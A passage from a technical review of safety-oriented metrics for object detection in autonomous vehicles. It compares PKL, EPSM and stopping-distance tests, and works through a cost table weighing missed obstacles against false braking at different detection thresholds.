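For the SSN detector, PKL improves when the nearest car disappears from its output. The path planned without that car is closer to the correct one, perhaps because two errors cancel out. PKL is therefore unsuitable as the only metric for a system that must miss almost nothing.

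Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that the two metrics indicate safety from different perspectives and should be used together. They compared the metrics with each other and with deliberate errors, but not with collisions, so their study does not show which metric measures safety more accurately.

### Assumed driving and free parameters

PKL is limited by the quality of its planner. It does not penalize missing an object that the planner would drive around anyway, though a car with different software might hit it. The other metrics also assume a way of driving, though less visibly. Volk and colleagues use the RSS distances, which Gamerdinger and colleagues say do not give the best results in critical situations. The stopping-distance test assumes that the car brakes in its lane without swerving.

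The number of free parameters is another weakness. The Object Criticality Model has three cut-offs, beyond which distance, time or the path no longer adds to an object's weight. EPSM has many more, including the factors of 16 and 4 and the exponent of 5. The meaning of a score is also a matter of choice. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 means "good" in the comprehensive safety metric and "bad" in EPSM, although both also describe it as "low probability of minor injuries".

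Average precision also contains arbitrary choices, since it implicitly treats a distant leaf and a nearby block alike. But a developer can tune a metric with many parameters until a favoured detector wins. The stopping-distance test has only three parameters (speed, delay and deceleration), and engineers can measure all of them on a real car. This makes it a better first choice for stationary obstacles, with the more elaborate metrics as a supplement in moving traffic.

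Volk et al. and Gamerdinger et al. point out that none of the scores can guarantee that the whole vehicle is safe, because planning and control can fail even when detection is perfect.

### When the highest recall is not the safest choice

Danger-weighted metrics do not determine how many false alarms a developer should accept to avoid one more miss. Hodge and colleagues point out that the detector with the highest recall may not offer the best trade-off for safety, because too many false alarms slow the system down and make its operators distrust it.

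*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) defines risk as the probability of each failure multiplied by its severity, added up over all failures. The system can fail to brake for a hazard or brake without one. The car brakes if either the ordinary object detector or the detector of unfamiliar images raises an alarm, so adding the second detector makes failures to brake rarer and unnecessary braking more common.

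A detector for unknown objects takes computing time from the object detector, which may deliver its result too late. By tuning both detectors together, Yuhas and Easwaran reduced the calculated risk by up to 42.3% compared with the object detector alone, with the same average computing load. That percentage depends on the severity assigned to each type of failure.

Suppose a car meets one dangerous obstacle in 1,000 hours of driving, and its detector can run at three thresholds. Each false alarm makes the car brake needlessly and carries a penalty of 1, while each missed obstacle carries a penalty of *M*. The table gives the expected penalty per 1,000 hours, which is the miss rate times *M* plus the number of false alarms.

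| Threshold | Recall | False alarms | Cost if *M* = 100 | Cost if *M* = 1,000 | Cost if *M* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10 | **20** | 110 | 1,010 |
| Medium | 95% | 40 | 45 | **90** | 540 |
| Loose | 99% | 400 | 401 | 410 | **500** |

The loose threshold detects 0.04 more obstacles than the medium one and raises 360 more false alarms, or 9,000 for each additional obstacle. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than 9,000 times as much harm as an instance of needless braking. If obstacles were ten times rarer, the ratio would have to exceed 90,000.

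Errors can be weighed by the crashes they cause, without counting money or comfort. Suppose one in ten missed obstacles and one in 10,000 needless brakings lead to a crash, and the crashes are equally severe. Then *M* is 1,000. The loose threshold causes about 0.041 crashes per 1,000 hours and the medium one 0.009. The loose threshold has the highest recall but is more than four times as dangerous as the medium one, so this example supports Hodge and colleagues.

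The best threshold can depend on the rest of the car. If a second sensor rejects 90% of the false alarms without losing any obstacles, the total weighted error at *M* = 1,000 becomes 101 for the strict threshold, 54 for the medium one and 50 for the loose one. The loose threshold, which has the highest recall, then becomes the safest choice. A team that picks the threshold from the detector's own false alarms, before adding the second sensor, would miss obstacles that the finished car could have found.

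Distrust is harder to put into such a table because the harm it causes does not rise evenly with each false alarm. A supervisor may tolerate 10 false alarms a day but at 50 ignore every alarm, including the correct ones. Measuring this effect would require a study of how people respond to alarms at different detection thresholds.
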